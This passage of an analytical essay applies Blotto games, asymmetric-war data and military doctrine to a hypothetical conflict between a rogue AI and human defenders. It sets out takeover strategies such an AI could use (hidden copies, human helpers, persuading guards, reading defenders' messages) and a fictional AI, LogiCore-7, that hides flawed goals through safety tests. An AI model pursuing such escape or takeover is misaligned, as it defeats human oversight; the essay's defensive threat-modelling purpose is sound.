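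otto.barten and Martin's list of important domains includes agency, long-term planning, manipulating people, hacking, and creating new science and technology. Agency and planning are abilities that would help an AI in any kind of fight, but there is no separate contest in planning that it could win and thereby take over. Counting them as extra points to defend would exaggerate the defenders' problem. It makes more sense to treat better planning as a larger budget for the AI.

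An attacker in the one-breach game wins by breaching any one of five points, but an attack on a layered defence has to get through every layer. If three layers each stop half of all attacks independently, only one attack in eight succeeds. But if all three layers share the same flaw, half of the attacks succeed, as they would against a single layer. The theorem is therefore most worrying if one ability, such as finding software flaws, would get an AI through layers that look independent.

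otto.barten and Martin illustrate layered defence with a fictional AI called LogiCore-7. It passes its safety tests despite a hidden flaw in its goals, plants copies of itself in neighbouring systems and breaks into control equipment at warehouses. Security software and wider monitoring then pick up the pattern, and people contain the AI before it can consolidate its position. LogiCore-7 has defeated one layer outright and has hacked successfully, yet it hasn't won. The story is invented, so it is no evidence that monitoring would work. It does show that its inventors don't regard every successful hack as a victory in a sufficient domain.

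### After a breach

The one-breach game ends with the attacker's first success. That is reasonable for a weapon that could kill most people in a single use, but less so for a stolen password or a power cut that engineers can repair. Paarporn and Marden discuss networks in which the defender needs only one working route from a source to a destination. In their example, three routes have four nodes each, and the attacker must break at least one node on every route. The defender can lose two routes and still succeed. Backup power lines and spare communication links work this way.

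Defenders may also be able to throw an intruder out. If they hold all five points half the time and recover from 80% of breaches, they lose only 10% of the time overall. But their chances fall with repeated attacks. A defender who survives 75% of attacks would survive five independent ones only about 24% of the time. The one-breach figures therefore overstate the AI's advantage if defenders can recover between attacks, and understate it if the AI can keep trying without penalty.

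The game also has a fixed list of points that both sides know. Defenders can shorten the list by disconnecting a system, and going from five points to four would raise a 50% chance of winning to 60%. But an AI might find a point that nobody knew about. The defenders would have put nothing there, so even a tiny attack would get through, however large their total budget.

Finally, the defender in this game can't attack the attacker's budget and can only wait for the next strike. Real defenders could go after the AI's money, computers or helpers. Since the defender's chance depends only on the ratio of *X* to *nY*, diverting a tenth of the defence budget to a counterattack improves that chance if it reduces the attacker's budget by more than a tenth. With five points and budgets of 10 and 1, the defender holds out 75% of the time. If it could halve the attacker's budget by spending 2 of its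 10 units, its chance would rise to about 84%, even with only 8 units left to protect its points.

otto.barten and Martin point out that a defensive AI outside the police might need permission from the attacking AI's owner before it could act. Waiting for permission would give the attacker time to strike again. An attacking AI that had gathered assets of its own would be more exposed, because it too would have several points to defend.

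## Does a weaker side gain by refusing the stronger side's kind of fight?

A side with few resources can open new contests that its opponent isn't ready for, or fight in a way that makes the opponent's strength hard to use.

### Adding contests

Suppose the stronger side has 4 units and the weaker side has 1 in a Colonel Blotto game, where whoever commits more units to a contest wins it. Over three contests of equal value, the weaker side wins nothing, because the stronger side can put 1⅓ units on each, more than the weaker side has in total. Over eight such contests, the stronger side can put an average of only half a unit on each, and the weaker side can expect to win one.

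The weaker side gives up six of the eight contests. It picks the other two at random and splits its single unit randomly between them, so each gets between 0 and 1. The stronger side also has to vary its amounts between 0 and 1, because a fixed pattern would leave known gaps. On average, the weaker side wins one of the two contests it enters.

Roberson, in *The Colonel Blotto game with applications to the economic, military and political sciences*, worked out how often each side should put a given amount on a single battlefield, and then how to combine those amounts into complete plans. With a quarter of its opponent's budget, the weaker side can expect these shares of the total value:

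| Number of equal contests | Weaker side's expected share |
|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 8% |
| 6 | 11.1% |
| 7 | 12.2% |
| 8 or more | 12.5% |

The weaker side gets most of its gain from adding the fifth contest, and gains nothing by adding more after the eighth. A side this weak can't expect more than an eighth of the total.

In the table, both sides can divide their resources as finely as they like, but police teams and warships come in whole units. Dziubiński (2025) solves many whole-unit cases in *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game*, including those in which the stronger side could match its opponent's entire force on every battlefield. With 12 units against 3, the solution covers three, four, six or eight battlefields but not five, the number at which the weaker side first gains anything in the table.

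*An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009) found that laboratory players behaved much as theory predicts. When the side with more resources on a battlefield always won it, players with fewer resources abandoned some battlefields at random, while richer players put something on all of them. When winning was partly a matter of luck, both sides spread their resources across the battlefields. Adding battlefields doesn't help the weaker side when luck matters in this way. If a side's chance of winning a battlefield equals its share of the resources there, and both sides spread evenly, a side with 1 unit for every 4 of its opponent's has a 20% chance on each battlefield, whether there are three or thirty.

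### Who opens new contests, and when it helps

In *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010), both sides can simultaneously add battlefields before they play the Blotto game. If their resources are unequal enough, the weaker side adds battlefields, but the stronger side never does. The added battlefields spread the stronger side's forces more thinly, so the weaker side more often has the larger force on a battlefield.

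A side that is only slightly weaker has little reason to add contests. In Roberson's solution, a side with half its opponent's budget can expect 22% of the total value over three contests and 25% over four or more. A side with two thirds of its opponent's budget can already expect as large a share over three contests as it would over more.

The weaker side gains nothing from extra contests in the General Lotto version, where each side must keep to its budget only on average. Paarporn and Marden's formula gives a side with 1 unit against 4 an expected 12.5%, even over three contests. That side stays out of each contest three quarters of the time and otherwise commits anything up to 2⅔ units. Because it can save units for large efforts, it doesn't need extra contests to spread its opponent's units thinly.

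Winning an eighth of the contests helps a side much more if it needs only one win than if it needs most of them. Suppose an AI has 4 units against the defenders' 1, but has to win several contests at once to keep control, such as those over electricity, repairs and public obedience, so the defenders need to win only one. By the one-breach formula, which also assumes that each side has to stay within its budget only on average, the defenders would stop the AI 37.5% of the time with three such contests and 75% with eight. An AI with a quarter of the defenders' resources would have the same chances if it needed only one breach. In both cases, adding a contest helps the weaker side only if the stronger side has to win it. If the AI can do without a country's ports, contesting them doesn't force it to spread its resources more thinly.

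A weaker side can also benefit from moving second. *Managing asymmetric conflict* (Dunne, García-Alonso and colleagues, 2005) models an incumbent, such as a government or a dominant firm, that faces challengers with fewer resources. Past investments lock the incumbent in, so a challenger can win by attacking in a way the incumbent has not prepared for.

### Two centuries of unequal wars

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, looked for a similar effect in wars fought between 1800 and 1998 that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. Most of the cases come from the Correlates of War database. Arreguín-Toft measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. A war counted as asymmetric if the stronger side still had at least five times its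 opponent's power. The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars.

Arreguín-Toft divided strategies into direct and indirect approaches. A direct approach aims to destroy the enemy's capacity to fight, usually by attacking or resisting its armed forces. An indirect approach aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight. The weaker side does this through guerrilla warfare, which inflicts losses while avoiding pitched battles. The stronger side does it through what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, especially by attacking civilians.

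| | Same approach | Opposite approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger side won | 76% | 37% |
| Weaker side won | 24% | 63% |
| Average length of war | 2.69 years | 4.86 years |

Arreguín-Toft attributes the difference to how long the war lasts. Nothing shields the weaker side from its opponent's greater power when both use the same approach. When their approaches differ, the war drags on, even though the stronger side's public and leaders expected a quick victory. Those leaders must then escalate, which costs more, or look incompetent. Opposite approaches also became more common, rising from about 6% of asymmetric wars in 1800–1849 to 22% in 1950–1998, while weaker sides won more often.

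### Unequal stakes

Andrew Mack offered another explanation in 1975 in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*. He observed that imperial powers had crushed resistance quickly in the late nineteenth century, but not in several conflicts after the Second World War. In Arreguín-Toft's summary, Mack argues that a much stronger state has less at stake because the war doesn't threaten its survival. Its weaker opponent is fighting for survival and will put up with more. As losses mount, the public or rival leaders in the stronger state force it to withdraw, even if it isn't losing on the battlefield.

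Arreguín-Toft objects that powerful states often care deeply about distant wars. Britain fought the Boers in South Africa partly because it believed that its route to India, and so its empire, depended on the result. Unequal stakes also don't explain why some of these wars end quickly, or why weaker sides came to win more often even though the imbalance of power stayed much the same.

The two explanations overlap in Vietnam, Mack's strongest case. Arreguín-Toft divides the American war there into four campaigns that ran partly at the same time:

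| Campaign | American approach | Opponents' approach | Who won it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing of North Vietnam | Indirect | Direct | North Vietnam |
| Battles between regular units | Direct | Direct | United States |
| Search-and-destroy missions against guerrillas | Direct | Indirect | Guerrillas |
| Forced resettlement and killing of guerrilla leaders | Indirect | Indirect | United States |

In Arreguín-Toft's account, American forces had defeated North Vietnam militarily by 1969, but the North kept fighting and waited for American opinion to turn. The United States withdrew in 1973. Arreguín-Toft accepts that political pressure at home forced the withdrawal, as Mack's argument predicts, but thinks such pressure builds only when victory takes longer than people expected.

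### How far the data support a cause

The 63% figure rests on few wars. Arreguín-Toft's percentages imply that only about 22 of 170 wars involved opposite approaches, and that the weaker side won 14 of them. If five of those 14 had gone the other way, the difference from same-approach wars would no longer be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The percentages also imply that weaker sides won about 35 wars using the same approach as their opponents, so most weaker sides that won did not refuse the stronger side's kind of fight.

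Some of those winners were weak only by this measure of power, which ignores technology and training. In the list of wars, China is classed as the stronger side in the Second Opium War, which it lost to Britain and France, and Russia as the stronger side in the war it lost to Japan in 1904–1905. An AI with superhuman abilities but few people and machines would look weak by the same measure.

Some of Arreguín-Toft's coding decisions could also favour the theory. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, and long wars between sides with opposite approaches seem more likely to end that way. He classed strategic bombing as indirect if it killed civilians and continued after damage reports had cast serious doubt on whether it worked. Bombing campaigns that were already failing were therefore more likely to count as indirect, which makes it less surprising that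 indirect attacks on direct defenders tended to fail.

About 23% of the wars involved more than one combination of approaches. Arreguín-Toft coded these wars by the last combination if they came one after another, and by the one he judged most important if they ran at the same time. Vietnam had two campaigns in which the sides used the same approach and two in which they used opposite approaches. He coded it as a war of opposite approaches because he thought the direct campaign against the guerrillas had decided it. That judgement is hard to make without being influenced by who won.

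He replies that giving each war one code makes the test harder for his theory, because a stronger side has more means to adapt after a failure and the final code hides its earlier defeats. When he coded each combination of approaches separately, the weaker side won 78% of those with opposite approaches and 23% of the rest. This answers part of the objection, but campaigns within one war affect each other, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases would be.

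Even accurate coding wouldn't show that the choice of approach caused the result. Guerrillas need a sanctuary, such as mountains or forest, and a supportive population, both of which would help a weaker side under any strategy. Arreguín-Toft found that weaker sides without outside support were still three times as likely to win when the approaches differed, so foreign help probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. But that check doesn't rule out terrain or popular support at home as explanations.

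Nationalism and the spread of modern small arms might also explain why weaker sides won more often after 1945, when guerrilla warfare was more common too. But even in the listed wars that began before 1900, the weaker side won more often when the two sides took opposite approaches (five of nine wars) than when they took the same approach (13 of 92). Nine wars are too few to settle the matter. Arreguín-Toft acknowledges that some data are missing and that even a perfect dataset would show only a correlation, so he adds case studies.

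### Which side is weaker here?

An AI could be the best hacker in the world and still control only a tiny share of its money, machines and people. It would then be the weaker side overall, and the Blotto results suggest it should open many contests, perhaps by attacking networks in several countries at once. It could also hide copies of itself and avoid unnecessary confrontations. Like guerrillas, it would need sanctuaries, such as computers that nobody checks, and probably people willing to help it.

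The war data don't imply that such an AI would have a 63% chance of taking over. In Arreguín-Toft's framework, the stronger side is the attacker, and it often loses by giving up and going home, as the United States did in Vietnam. People defending their own institutions have nowhere to withdraw to, and by Mack's reasoning they would have as much at stake as any weak state fighting for survival. Guerrilla methods might therefore help an AI survive without bringing it any closer to control. The study also leaves out wars in which the balance of forces shifted dramatically towards equality, and an AI that began with little might come to rule through such a shift.

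When defenders are stronger overall, moving the fight off the networks lets them use resources that the AI can't match, so it isn't a guerrilla strategy. But a force built for short, decisive battles may be poor at hunting an opponent that hides. The US Army in Vietnam had trained to fight a regular army in Europe, while the North had one force for conventional battles and another for guerrilla warfare, and could shift between them. US Marines had some success living in villages and patrolling outwards with local fighters, but this was slow. Arreguín-Toft recommends preparing the public for a long war and training forces for this kind of fight. Defenders searching for hidden copies of an AI would probably need to do both.

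If the AI already controlled most of the networks and equipment the defenders relied on, the defenders would be the weaker side and would have more reason to refuse a direct fight. But guerrilla warfare leaves farms, families and towns in the opponent's hands, so the harm done to them depends on the opponent's restraint. In 1900, Boer commanders chose to fight on as guerrillas partly because they trusted British civility. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children then died in British concentration camps. In the Caucasus, Russian troops cut down most of Chechnya's forests to deprive the guerrillas of cover, and resistance collapsed once artillery could reach their mountain strongholds.

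An AI might show no more restraint, and it would have no voters to turn against the war. The defenders could still try to wear down the will of the people who worked for it, but if the AI could manage without those people, prolonging the war wouldn't create the political pressure that drove the United States out of Vietnam.

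## What does military doctrine say about making an enemy fight where it is weak?

Guerrillas refuse battle with a stronger army because they would lose. Regular armies adopted a similar idea after the First World War, in which years of attacks on prepared trenches caused millions of casualties and barely moved the Western Front. Military doctrine, the ideas an army teaches about how to fight, now includes a good deal of advice on choosing the place and pace of a battle. Much of it goes back to Basil Liddell Hart, a British officer turned military writer, and John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel.

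### Liddell Hart's indirect approach

Liddell Hart first published his theory of the indirect approach in 1929. He argued that an attack along the line the enemy expects tends to strengthen the enemy, because it pushes the defending troops back towards their own reserves and supplies. He therefore advised commanders to throw the enemy off balance before attacking, and he called this loss of balance dislocation.

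An attacker can dislocate an army physically by forcing it to face a new direction, splitting it, or threatening its supplies or its line of retreat. Psychological dislocation follows when its commander suddenly realises what has happened and feels trapped. Marching round behind an army often achieves both. But if the army has time to turn round, the attacker meets a new front.

An attacker can impose the place of battle by threatening several places at once. The Regimental Rogue's *The Essence Of War* includes Liddell Hart's axiom of advancing along a line that threatens alternative objectives. Suppose an army marches towards a point between two towns, and the defender has one reserve force. If the defender sends the reserve to the first town, the attacker turns towards the second. The attacker chooses the battlefield because it decides last, as long as it can turn faster than the reserve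 can come back.

Liddell Hart supported the theory with a survey of wars from ancient Greece to 1914. He found only six decisive campaigns in which the winner had planned a direct approach, and he thought two of those, the Prussian victories of 1866 and 1870, had become indirect by accident. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because he classed an approach as indirect if it dislocated the enemy. An army that wins decisively has nearly always dislocated its enemy by the end, so it is hard to see what result could have counted against the theory.

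In *Liddell Hart and the Weight of History* (1988), the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued that after the Second World War Liddell Hart exaggerated his own influence on German tank warfare, with help from German generals who had reasons to please him. Germany's early victories are weaker evidence for the indirect approach than Liddell Hart claimed, though the approach could still be good advice.

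### Boyd's cycle

Boyd began with combat between fighter aircraft and later applied his ideas to conflict in general. He described each side as going through a cycle of four steps, in which it observes, orients (works out what the observations imply), decides and acts. Each action changes the situation, so both sides have to start again. A side that repeatedly completes the cycle faster gains an advantage that grows with each cycle, because its opponent is responding to a situation that no longer exists.

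Suppose one side needs 4 hours for a cycle and the other needs 24. By the time the slower side acts on what it observed, the faster side has acted six times. The faster side sets the pace and largely determines where the fighting happens, because its opponent spends the conflict responding to threats. Boyd adds, in one of his own charts in *Boyd's Big Ideas* (2017), that a faster rhythm makes a side look unpredictable, which causes confusion and disorder among its opponents.

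INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010) describes the common belief that the shorter cycle always wins as an over-simplification. A side that quickly misreads the situation only makes its mistakes sooner. Jim Storr, a British officer, denied that armies work in cycles at all. If a division takes at least 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, its cycle should last at least 36 hours, yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted much faster. Storr's explanation is that armies observe, orient and act continuously but make decisions only occasionally.

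Even if the cycle is a fair description, thinking faster shortens only part of it. Suppose people take two hours to reach a decision and an AI takes one second. If carrying out the decision means running a network command that takes a minute, the people need 121 minutes and the AI needs 61 seconds, so the AI is about 119 times as fast. If it means moving equipment to a site ten hours away, the people need 12 hours and the AI needs just over ten, so the AI is only 1.2 times as fast. Defenders who could shift a conflict to slow physical work would remove most of the AI's speed advantage.

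### Surfaces and gaps

The U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 1 Warfighting*, a short manual from 1997, turned many of these ideas into official doctrine. It defines tempo as the consistent ability to operate quickly. Only speed relative to the enemy matters, so slowing the enemy down is as good as speeding up. No force can keep up a high speed indefinitely, so it should save its bursts of speed for when they matter most.

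The manual calls an enemy's strengths surfaces and its weaknesses gaps. A gap can be a hole in a defensive line, a moment when troops are exposed, or a task they do badly. Whether something is a gap depends on who is attacking. A forest is a surface to tanks, which cannot drive through it easily, and a gap to infantry, who can slip through unseen. Similarly, a power company's network might be a gap to an AI that is good at hacking, while a locked building with no network connection is a surface to it.

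Gaps rarely last, so the Marines look for them constantly. If the main attack runs into a surface while another unit finds a gap, the commander redirects support to that unit. This works only if junior officers can act without waiting for permission, so their commanders tell them what to achieve and why, and let them decide how. Defenders would find this hard to copy if several agencies had to approve each step they took against an AI.

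Some weaknesses aren't worth attacking. The U.S. Marine Corps calls a weakness a critical vulnerability only if exploiting it would do the most damage to the enemy's ability to resist. An AI's inability to replace a broken server would be a critical vulnerability if the AI had no one to do the repair, but only a nuisance if it could hire a technician.

When the enemy has no gap, a force can try to create one by combining weapons so that protection against the first exposes the enemy to the second. Soldiers who take cover from machine-gun fire become easy targets for grenades, and if they run from the grenades, they run into the gunfire. Defenders facing an AI could look for similar pairs of measures in different domains. For example, a search of computer networks could drive the AI to rely on human helpers while police wait for those helpers.

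The Marine Corps Association's *The Case for Revising Warfighting* points out that US joint doctrine has added space and cyberspace as domains since the manual was published in 1997. But the manual's definition of a gap covers any weakness in time, space or capability, so it can apply to a choice between domains as well as between places.

### The Ardennes, May 1940

Germany's defeat of France is the best-known example of this kind of warfare. French commanders had fortified the border with Germany and expected the main attack to come through central Belgium. The Germans had originally planned a similar attack, but early in 1940 they moved most of their tanks south, opposite the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills that the French thought would delay a modern army.

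On 10 May, one German army group attacked the Netherlands and northern Belgium. The best French and British divisions advanced to meet it, along with the French Seventh Army, which had earlier belonged to the central reserve. Liddell Hart later cited this advance as an example of luring an opponent into a false move. Meanwhile, seven of Germany's ten tank divisions were crossing the Ardennes. Traffic jammed the narrow roads, where a heavy air attack might have done great damage.

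The Germans reached the River Meuse near Sedan on 12 May. French commanders expected them to wait several days for more artillery. Instead, German aircraft bombed the French positions for hours on 13 May, and infantry crossed the river that afternoon in rubber boats. Many of the French reservists defending Sedan fled that evening after hearing that German tanks were already behind them, although no German tanks had yet crossed.

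The French reserves nearby had orders to counterattack but did not until the next morning. By then the Germans had built a bridge and were bringing tanks over it. A French armoured division was also due to attack on 14 May, but the general in charge postponed the attack and spread the division's tanks along a defensive line. The German tanks turned west, leaving a long, thinly protected flank behind them.

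Winston Churchill wrote that on 16 May he asked the French commander-in-chief where the strategic reserve was and learned that there was none. The next day, German commanders briefly halted their leading tanks because they feared an attack on the flank. The French attacks that did come were too small to stop the advance. On 20 May the Germans reached the Channel coast, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium.

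The Germans covered about 230 kilometres in the week after the crossing. The French wouldn't have had to match that speed to counter them. A strong counterattack on the evening of 13 May would have met infantry without tanks, and even a few days later, a large reserve might have cut the tanks off from the infantry behind them. The plan worked because each French response came too late for the situation it was meant for, much as Boyd's theory would suggest.

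### A better gamble

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the Perry World House research centre, Weisiger (2025) uses this campaign to question how much a superior intelligence could achieve in war. French and British generals might have cut off and encircled the attackers if they had understood the plan sooner and diverted forces to the Ardennes. Weisiger argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might find the best possible gamble, but it would still be a gamble because capable opponents learn to be unpredictable.

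An invented example shows how this limit works. Suppose the Allies have one reserve and the Germans have these chances of success:

| | Reserve in the north | Reserve behind Sedan |
|---|---|---|
| Attack through the Ardennes | 90% | 20% |
| Attack through central Belgium | 30% | 60% |

If the Allies choose at random, putting the reserve in the north 40% of the time, the Germans succeed 48% of the time whichever route they take. If the Allies always send the reserve north, the Germans can attack through the Ardennes and succeed 90% of the time. If the Germans could read the Allies' orders before attacking, the Allies would do best to keep the reserve behind Sedan, and the Germans would then take the Belgian route and succeed 60% of the time.

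So Weisiger's argument is strongest against an AI that has to guess what defenders will do. It is weaker if the AI can read their messages, or if they follow published emergency procedures and are as predictable as the Allies were in 1940. The argument also assumes that no option is close to certain. Weisiger thinks hacking is the area where an AGI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin, but points out that it would have no reliable way into computers that defenders keep physically separate from other networks. Access is still possible, since the Stuxnet worm reached such computers, apparently on portable drives.

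Weisiger writes about countries that use AGI against other countries. Weisiger also expects real AI systems to have blind spots that a motivated opponent could find. Some other obstacles in the essay, such as fear of nuclear retaliation, might restrain an AI with no territory or population much less than they would restrain a state.

### Depth and reserves

The political scientist Stephen Biddle doubts that new weapons or clever manoeuvres can reliably beat a well-organised defence. In *Military Power* (2004), he argued that results depend heavily on force employment, meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons. Defenders do well when they spread their positions over a deep area, hide them, and hold back a large reserve for counterattacks. An attacker who breaks through the first positions meets more behind them, and the reserve has time to arrive.

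In articles published in 2022 and 2023, Biddle saw the same pattern in Ukraine. Russian forces advanced quickly in places during the first weeks of the invasion, and Ukrainian forces broke through a thinly held front near Kharkiv in September 2022. Both sides made much slower progress against deep, prepared defences, despite drones and precision weapons. By this reasoning, the French lost at Sedan largely because their front was thin and had little behind it, so a similar attack on a deeper defence might well have failed.

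The Marine Corps manual favors attack, but it gives defenders some of the same advice. An attacking army loses soldiers and uses up fuel and ammunition as it advances, until it has to stop at what the manual calls the culminating point. It is then most vulnerable to a counterattack. Defenders can also choose the battlefield by waiting in ambush, if they can get the enemy to come to them.

According to military doctrine, choosing where to fight gives the attacker the advantage when the defenders are stretched thin, their reserves are committed or slow, and something vital is within quick reach. The defenders have the advantage when the attacker must pass through successive layers of defence while a reserve remains free to move. The outcome depends on whether the attacker can get through all the layers before the defenders can respond.

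On a computer network, five layers of defense that each take an AI 20 minutes to get through would delay it by only 100 minutes, too little for defenders who need six hours to respond. If one layer required a person to drive for ten hours and unlock a cabinet, the defenders would have enough time. A layered defense against an AI should therefore include tasks it cannot do quickly, since extra layers of software may add only minutes.

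An AI's attack may also never reach its culminating point. Tanks run out of fuel as they advance, but an AI that captures computers can use them to run more copies of itself, so its attack could grow stronger as it spreads. The attack would weaken only if holding or repairing things used up resources faster than the AI could acquire them.

### What an AI would not feel

Doctrine about speed and the search for gaps seems to apply fairly well to an AI. An AI could examine thousands of systems at once and exploit a weakness before anyone had time to fix it. Copies of one AI might also cooperate without the years of shared training that Marines need, though they might share blind spots. Defenders can take advantage of the search by planting decoys. The Marine manual warns that an enemy may disguise a surface, or strong point, as a gap, and security teams already set up fake systems to attract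 hackers.

The psychological parts are less certain to apply to an AI. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* quotes his aim of trapping an adversary in "uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic, chaos". An AI can be uncertain or confused, since false information can mislead any decision-maker, but there is little reason to expect it to panic. An AI given the false report at Sedan might have sent its forces to the wrong place, but it probably wouldn't have run away.

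Liddell Hart relied heavily on these human reactions, and approved of Napoleon's saying that in war the moral is to the physical as three to one. Defenders who surprised an AI might therefore gain much less than the Germans gained by surprising the French. The AI could still use shock against the human defenders.

An AI might also have no central command that could collapse. In 2006, Israel had complete control of the air over Lebanon but could not find and destroy Hezbollah's dispersed forces or its main command centres. Independent copies of an AI could be even harder to defeat by attacking their command, because each might be able to carry on alone. If the copies relied on a central system or on messages to one another, defenders could try to cut them off from that system or from each other. This physical dislocation, like cutting off supplies, doesn't depend on the enemy feeling fear.

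Liddell Hart observed that great commanders would rather cross mountains, deserts or swamps than attack a strong position, because natural obstacles are more predictable than human resistance. The opposite choice might be better for an AI with poor physical skills. The hypothetical AI that scores 6 in persuasion and only 2 in physical operations might find people easier to get past than a mountain. Defenders who left a remote site lightly guarded because it was hard to reach might judge the terrain correctly but underestimate how easily the AI could persuade the guards.

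All of this advice is public, and an AI trained on large amounts of text has probably absorbed it. Liddell Hart noted that when a line of least resistance is obvious, the opponent can see it too and may soon strengthen it. An AI that knows it is bad at physical work can expect defenders to shift the conflict to physical work, and can start recruiting helpers or stockpiling equipment before it attacks. Defenders can also prepare by keeping some of their people and equipment in reserve until they know where the AI is exposed.

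## When can a state answer an attack in a different domain, and what does it cost?

A commander who threatens two towns at once chooses where to fight within a single campaign. Governments have a wider choice, because they can respond to an attack by acting on another continent or by using a different kind of instrument. Strategists have argued since the 1960s about when this helps, mostly with nuclear powers in mind.

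### Widening a conflict and intensifying it

In 1965 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn distinguished between increasing the intensity of a conflict and widening its area. Later writers call these vertical and horizontal escalation. If two countries are fighting over an island, using heavier weapons there is vertical escalation, while attacking the enemy's base on another continent is horizontal. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan et al., 2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force, uses "horizontal" in this geographic sense. HCSS's *Back to the Brink* also counts moves into another domain, so under its definition, responding to a hack by freezing the hacker's bank account is horizontal escalation too.

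Morgan and colleagues warn that labelling escalation "vertical" or "horizontal" often explains little. A blockade of the enemy's homeland during a small regional war could be both. The two sides may also disagree about whether anything has escalated. In 1995 NATO planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence target in western Bosnia for purely practical reasons, but Serbian leaders took the new weapon as a major escalation.

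Cross-domain deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack in one domain by threatening to answer it in another. According to *Cross-domain deterrence* (2019), an academic book, the concept emerged near the end of George W. Bush's presidency, when officials were worried about threats to American satellites and computer networks. The Pentagon recognises land, sea, air, space and cyberspace as domains, but not law or finance. A reply in another domain doesn't have to escalate the conflict, since expelling a few diplomats, for example, may be much milder than the hack that prompted it.

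A state that can't reply to an attack in kind may have to respond in a different domain. Morgan and colleagues call this an escalation dilemma, in which the state must either leave the attack unanswered or cross some other threshold and accept the risks of doing so. Defenders who couldn't match an AI at hacking would face this dilemma from the start.

### What each domain is good for

Lindsay and Gartzke (2020), in *Politics by many other means*, argue that military domains differ in how well they suit coercion, warfighting and deception. A state that replies in a different domain therefore changes what its reply can achieve, as well as its chances of winning. In related work on sea power, they note that navies let a country exert influence far from home, but the mobility and stealth of ships leave others unsure where that power will be and for how long. This uncertainty helps with surprise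 but makes a promise to defend a particular place less convincing.

Hacking is poorly suited to making threats because a state that reveals how it would break into a network also tells its opponent what to repair. Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, cite the resulting rule that cyber weapons are better used than threatened, and that the reverse is true of nuclear weapons. A government that wants to deter hackers therefore has a reason to threaten sanctions or force, which still work after the opponent has heard about them. An AI that relied on hacking would struggle to make credible threats unless it already controlled something it could damage at will.

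### The plan to strike somewhere else

The United States considered horizontal escalation most seriously after 1979, when the Iranian revolution and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan raised fears of a Soviet attack in the Persian Gulf. American forces would have struggled to defend Iran on the ground. *Horizontal Escalation* (Fitzsimmons, 2019) describes a top secret 1980 Pentagon paper that examined ten ways to respond elsewhere, including strikes on Cuba, naval blockades and support for rebels in countries allied with Moscow. Such a response could help by inflicting further losses on the Soviet Union, by gaining something to trade in a settlement or by drawing Soviet forces away from Iran.

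The officials involved disagreed. Those who thought Iran was indefensible saw the options as a risky alternative to surrender or nuclear war. Others, including the senior policy official Walter Slocombe, were more sceptical. Slocombe wrote that striking Cuba and other feasible options wouldn't matter enough to Moscow, and that the US couldn't rely on the ones that would, such as a Chinese attack on the Soviet Union, because they weren't feasible enough.

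Ronald Reagan's administration took up the idea with more enthusiasm. Its officials said the United States should be able to answer an attack in the Gulf by hitting back there or in Cuba, Libya, Vietnam or Soviet Asia. The idea influenced the navy most, and became one argument for a larger fleet. Official references to it faded after a few years, and nobody had to try it.

### Epstein's objections

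The political scientist Joshua Epstein criticised the proposal in a 1983 article subtitled "Sour Notes of a Recurrent Theme". Fitzsimmons summarises his argument, which challenges several of the proposal's premises.

The plan's supporters had to assume that Moscow cared enough about the place the United States would strike. Epstein argued that the easiest targets would have little coercive value. Morgan and colleagues say the idea failed because Soviet leaders might not mind losing a distant ally if they were winning the main war.

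Supporters could reply by choosing a more valuable target, but then they had to assume that Moscow wouldn't escalate further. Epstein thought the risk of further escalation was highest for the most valuable targets.

They also had to assume that Washington knew what Moscow valued. Epstein pointed out that such knowledge is uncertain even in peacetime, and that values change during a war.

Finally, the United States needed spare forces, because a second campaign would use ships and aircraft that the main one might need. The Cato Institute similarly complained that the Reagan administration's wider plans seemed in places to assign the same units to the Gulf and to Europe or East Asia.

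A simple calculation shows how the first two objections work together. Suppose an attacker would gain *G* from success, which has probability *s*. It expects retaliation with probability *p*, at a loss of *L*. Leaving its other costs aside, a threat deters it if

*p* × *L* > *s* × *G*

Suppose *G* is 10 and *s* is 0.8, so the attack is worth 8. The attacker is 90% sure that its opponent would strike a minor ally in response, but it would lose only 3, so its expected loss is 2.7. It would lose 15 from a strike on its own territory, but it thinks there is only a 30% chance that its opponent would dare, so its expected loss is 4.5. Both losses are smaller than 8, so neither threat is enough to deter the attack. These numbers are invented, but any state whose options for retaliation range from safe but trivial to painful but reckless has the same problem.

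Fitzsimmons tested the idea on a modern case, a Russian invasion of the Baltic states. NATO could strike Russian forces in Syria at fairly low cost and with modest risk, but a few thousand troops there would matter little to a government that had risked war with NATO. A naval blockade would threaten a larger loss, since Russia shipped over 80% of its crude oil and condensate exports by sea. But a blockade works slowly, and Russia could still trade overland with China. A war in the Baltic would also probably stop much of the shipping anyway, and threatening a loss the opponent already expects adds no pressure.

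Fitzsimmons still sees a limited use for horizontal escalation. Before a war, uncertainty about where NATO might respond could make an attack less attractive to Moscow. During a crisis, a strike elsewhere could show that NATO was willing to take risks.

### When the weaker side widens the war

The 2026 war with Iran offers better evidence than the American plans, because a state carried the strategy out. Iran couldn't match the American air and missile strikes that damaged its forces, but it could reach places that the United States and its partners had to protect. Inside Story, an Australian magazine, reported damage near civilian airport facilities in Kuwait and strikes on tankers near the Strait of Hormuz. Insurance for Gulf shipping became more expensive, and oil futures jumped. Pape (2026), in *Escalation trap visible in Gulf conflict*, describes widening a war in this way as a common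 choice for weaker states when direct confrontation becomes difficult.

Iran avoided the Cuban problem by choosing a target its opponents plainly cared about, Gulf oil. The choice also fits the result from Blotto games that a weaker side gains by adding contests its opponent can't ignore. The price rises prove that Iran could impose costs on its opponents, but they don't prove that those costs changed American decisions.

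### Replies to hacking

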